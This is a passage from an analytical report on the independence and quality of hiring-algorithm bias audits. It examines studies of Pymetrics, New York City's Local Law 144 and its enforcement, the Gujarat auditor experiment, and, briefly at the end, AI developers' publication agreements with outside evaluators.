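Only 40.2% of the applicants in the study reported their race, whereas Pymetrics had claimed to the auditors that at least 75% did so in its survey. Much of the difference may be because employers could decide not to let Pymetrics collect this information. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data make their results an underestimate. That is surely right for the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among the positions they could not test.

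The study applies a US standard to applicants from around the world. Of those who gave a country, only about 35% were in the United States, so US employment law will not cover many of these positions. Even where it does, adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but doesn't by itself make a practice illegal. The researchers had no data on job performance, could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available, and did not know how employers used the recommendations.

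The study doesn't establish why the disparities arose either. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the study's co-authors, guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She added that the employees on whom Pymetrics trained its models were probably not very diverse. Both explanations seem plausible.

Stanford HAI's summary overstates the evidence by saying that such tools "increase racial bias", because the researchers did not observe how the same employers would have screened applicants without Pymetrics. It also gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that is the share of applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%.

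### Two agreements with the same vendor

Pymetrics later gave Bommasani and colleagues data on terms much like those in the audit contract, including the 30-day review, the company's right to have its fixes recorded in the publication, and the 24-hour deadline for deleting data. The researchers still published findings against Pymetrics, so these terms evidently don't prevent critical research.

The data agreement differs from the audit contract in other ways. It does not mention payment, and the study's paper has no funding statement, so it is unclear who paid for the research. The agreement describes the research loosely, as including "various group-level analyses", and does not require the researchers to accept Pymetrics' definition of fairness. It also bars each side from using the other's name in publicity without written consent, while the audit contract allowed Pymetrics an initial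 press release. No one from Pymetrics co-wrote the study.

The researchers still depended on the company. They discussed their data cleaning with its data scientists, relied on it to run the 495 models, and thanked Polli, among others, for help with the data. Pymetrics could have ended the agreement on 30 days' notice.

Payment may have mattered, but the paid auditors had the bias group from one project and no records of real applicants across jobs. With that data, they could not have found the disparities that the unpaid team found, whoever had paid them.

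Harver, which acquired Pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*). Marketplace could not reach Pymetrics before publishing *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* (2026).

### Measuring each position

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. In Smith's interview, Rishi Bommasani adds that vendors should do this for every model, and that employers should ask for the results before buying. Measuring each position separately would have exposed the disparities in the study, but it works poorly for positions with few applicants. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data for the researchers to test for adverse impact against Black applicants.

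Employers have reason to ask for more than a certificate. Pymetrics has since had further audits, including BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which the city's law on hiring tools required. Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, on a BABL AI audit for the same law, says that meeting the audit requirements ensures its tools are "fair and unbiased". Bana told Smith that buyers tend to take such findings at face value.

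She suggests that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever the algorithm recommends, and see how they fare. An employer that hired some of these applicants could compare their work with that of hires the tool had recommended, and begin to learn whether the games predict job performance.

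## Proposals for independent auditing standards and how they have worked

Critics of vendor-paid audits have proposed stricter rules for auditors, a public body to oversee them, and a legal right for researchers to study vendors' data. BABL AI says it follows one such set of rules in its audits of the Pymetrics tool under New York City's hiring law. A field experiment in India tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit.

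### What the proposals would change

ForHumanity, Ryan Carrier's organisation, wants AI audits to resemble financial ones. It writes fixed pass-or-fail criteria and certifies people to apply them. Auditors can't advise the companies they audit, including on how to prepare for the audit.

The Northeastern audit would have broken this rule by including suggestions for improvement, but not by charging a fee, since companies also pay their financial auditors. One model for the rule is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act bars accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. A firm that audited a system it had helped design would be checking its own work, and it might not want to lose the consulting fees.

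Fixed criteria make it harder for an auditor to go easy on a client, but someone has to choose them. If the criteria require only pooled impact ratios, even a strict auditor will miss disparities that the pooling hides.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues looked at how audits work in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They argue that audits are unlikely to hold anyone accountable without institutions that support and police the auditors. One option is an oversight body that accredits auditors and can withdraw accreditation, like the one the US has for accounting firms that audit public companies. Accreditation mainly guards against incompetence and serious misconduct. The body could also assign auditors to companies, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient one.

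Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. Their model is the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. They also want agencies to explore using existing investigative powers to obtain vendors' data.

Mandatory access, unlike certification, would take away vendors' power to decide whether outsiders can examine them. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing so. Researchers with access wouldn't regularly assess every tool, as annual auditors do, but they could ask questions that a vendor would never pay an auditor to ask.

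### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

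- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer did.
- Independent technical staff measured a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants responded by polluting less.

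The experiment is strong evidence that auditors skew their results in favor of clients who choose and pay them, and that better incentives can largely stop this. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays. A central fund for hiring auditors might achieve much less without random assignment and re-checks.

A re-check also requires a measurement that can be repeated. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same plant, take another reading and compare it with a legal limit. Part of a hiring audit can be re-checked in the same way, since two auditors with the same records should calculate the same impact ratios. But there are no agreed rules on which applicants to include, whether to pool jobs, which cut-off to use, or how to treat people who don't state their race. An auditor can make these choices in a client's favour without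 reporting any false numbers.

Auditors also need to keep their records, but Northeastern's contract required its auditors to delete theirs. Random assignment alone would not have helped much in that case, because another auditor with the same scope would probably have reached the same verdict.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and publication of the results. An employer in the city may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

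The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as one "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. It disqualifies anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also disqualifies anyone who, during the audit, works for the vendor or an employer using the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

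An ordinary audit fee evidently doesn't count as a disqualifying financial interest. In one of the rule's examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit and the vendor supplies the data to the auditor. According to Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Publishes FAQs*, the city's guidance also lets a vendor commission an independent audit of its own tool, although the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit happens. The tests of employment and financial interest apply only during the audit, so hoping to be hired again the next year doesn't disqualify an auditor either. The Northeastern team would probably have counted as independent under the rule.

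In a letter included in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked the city which firms would qualify as auditors and what professional standards would apply to them. A commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* warned that auditors have economic interests and might favour large clients. The final rule does not require auditors to be licensed or accredited and sets no professional standards for them.

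The auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must also state how many people were left out of the calculations because their race or sex is unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

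This goes further than the 2020 audit because the auditor must use data on real applicants, if there is enough of it, and must report on combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

The rule does not set a pass mark, however. One of its worked examples gives an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 people, and the employer in the example could still use the tool. Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) notes that the city has also set no specific requirement for statistical significance and leaves that to the auditor.

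The rule also does not require separate results for each position. An audit may pool data from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum for that contribution. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's worked example because it seems to merge all applicants, regardless of job or employer.

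### What employers published

Few employers have posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

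For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires a new audit each year if the employer keeps using the tool, but they found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

Just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but no ratio comparing the sexes alone fell below that level. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a full audit reports up to 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of full audits would contain at least one.

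The quality of the audits is a bigger concern than the ratios. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rule requires. About a sixth of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and one auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Gerchick and colleagues also couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses, so a job seeker reading one could not tell how relevant it was to that employer.

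Missing data makes even a correct ratio hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If that group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and there are x unknown applicants, its true selection rate r must satisfy

s / (n + x) ≤ r ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

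On this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure would be 28%, which is still high for audits that employers and vendors cite as proof of fairness.

### How the city enforced the law

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller released an audit that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective."

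DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's findings. DCWP had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP also hadn't consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

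The Comptroller's second look is the closest these audits have come to a re-check like those in Gujarat. It suggests that even a review of the published documents can catch many problems if the reviewer knows what to look for.

DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still identified the Comptroller's report as the main development under the law. Through the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the city has also ordered a study of how such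 tools affect employees.

### BABL AI's audits of the Pymetrics tool

BABL AI audited the Pymetrics tool under the law in 2023 and 2025. It addressed the first report to Pymetrics and the second to Harver, the new owner, so the vendor was evidently the client both times. Paramount hosts the Harver report from 2023 on its website. Standard Chartered hosts the 2025 report and Pymetrics' summary, *Understanding Your Assessment*.

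Both reports state that BABL AI meets the definitions of independence used by ForHumanity and Sarbanes-Oxley, and that its fees are "unrelated to the decision rendered". Its lead auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate for this law. Shea Brown, who led the 2023 audit, co-wrote ForHumanity's 2021 classification of AI audits with Carrier. These audits are therefore a fair test of what ForHumanity's independence rules can achieve when the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

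The vendor ran the bias tests itself. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff and watched some of the procedures. It then judged whether the vendor's testing, internal oversight and risk assessment met a list of criteria, and found that all three did in both years.

A vendor can pass the "disparate impact" section with ratios below 0.8 if it justifies or explains them. According to both reports, the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free" and covered only groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender, not by other characteristics such as age or disability. Harver's claim that meeting the requirements ensures "fair and unbiased" tools goes well beyond this.

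| | 2023 audit | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from | 2022 | 2024 |
| Impact ratio, Black applicants | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Impact ratio, Asian applicants | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| Impact ratio, Hispanic applicants | 0.971 | 0.918 |
| Impact ratio, white applicants | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Impact ratio, less selected gender | 0.975 | 0.992 |
| Lowest reported ratio for a combination | 0.871 (Asian women) | 0.917 (Hispanic men) |

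Both audits pool jobs and employers. The 2023 audit used data from all the models used in 2022 by employers with a presence in New York City, and the 2025 report gives a single set of ratios for the whole platform. The 2023 audit covers the last year of the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, and its ratio for Black applicants is close to their pooled ratio of 0.90. That pooled ratio did not show the adverse impact they found at individual positions.

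Pooling also makes the change between the two audits hard to interpret. Black applicants went from the lowest selection rate of the four main groups to the highest. Harver may have improved its models, or it may have gained and lost clients, and readers can't tell which from the published figures.

The 2025 tables leave out 317,513 applicants of unknown race, about two-thirds of the total. By the formula above, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. Applicants who gave their gender but not their race had a selection rate of about 53%, compared with 55% for those who gave both. The people missing from the race table therefore don't seem to have fared very differently overall, although their results by race are unknown.

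BABL AI aimed to establish that the vendor's results were free from material misstatement, but the 2023 tables contradict each other. The gender table lists 197,821 men. The table that combines gender with other categories should include only some of those men, but it lists 237,416. The labels for men and women in the gender table appear to be swapped.

The race table has a less obvious problem. It contains about 20,000 more applicants than the table for combinations of race and gender, but its selection rates imply almost exactly the same number of recommended applicants in each racial group. Someone probably counted people who gave a race but no gender as applicants but forgot to count their recommendations. Otherwise, Pymetrics rejected virtually all of them. With the totals from the combinations table, the impact ratio rises to about 0.94 for Black applicants and falls to about 0.89 for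 Asian applicants. Neither mistake takes a ratio below 0.8, but a routine re-check would catch mistakes like these.

Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by BABL AI in which a tool had failed in any respect. According to *BABL AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, the firm can also give a verdict of "Minor Remediations" or "Fail". The lack of published failures is weak evidence of leniency, because a vendor has little reason to circulate a failed audit and can fix the problem or try another auditor. For the same reason, it is hard to judge from the published passes how demanding the audits are.

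### AI developers' agreements with evaluators

AI developers made comparable agreements with outside evaluators in 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) says that the company can't veto reports by the nonprofit METR but can require narrow redactions, and that its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that METR and three other groups can publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Northeastern had much the same rights under its contract in 2020. The agreements may differ more in funding, since METR has in the past declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models.
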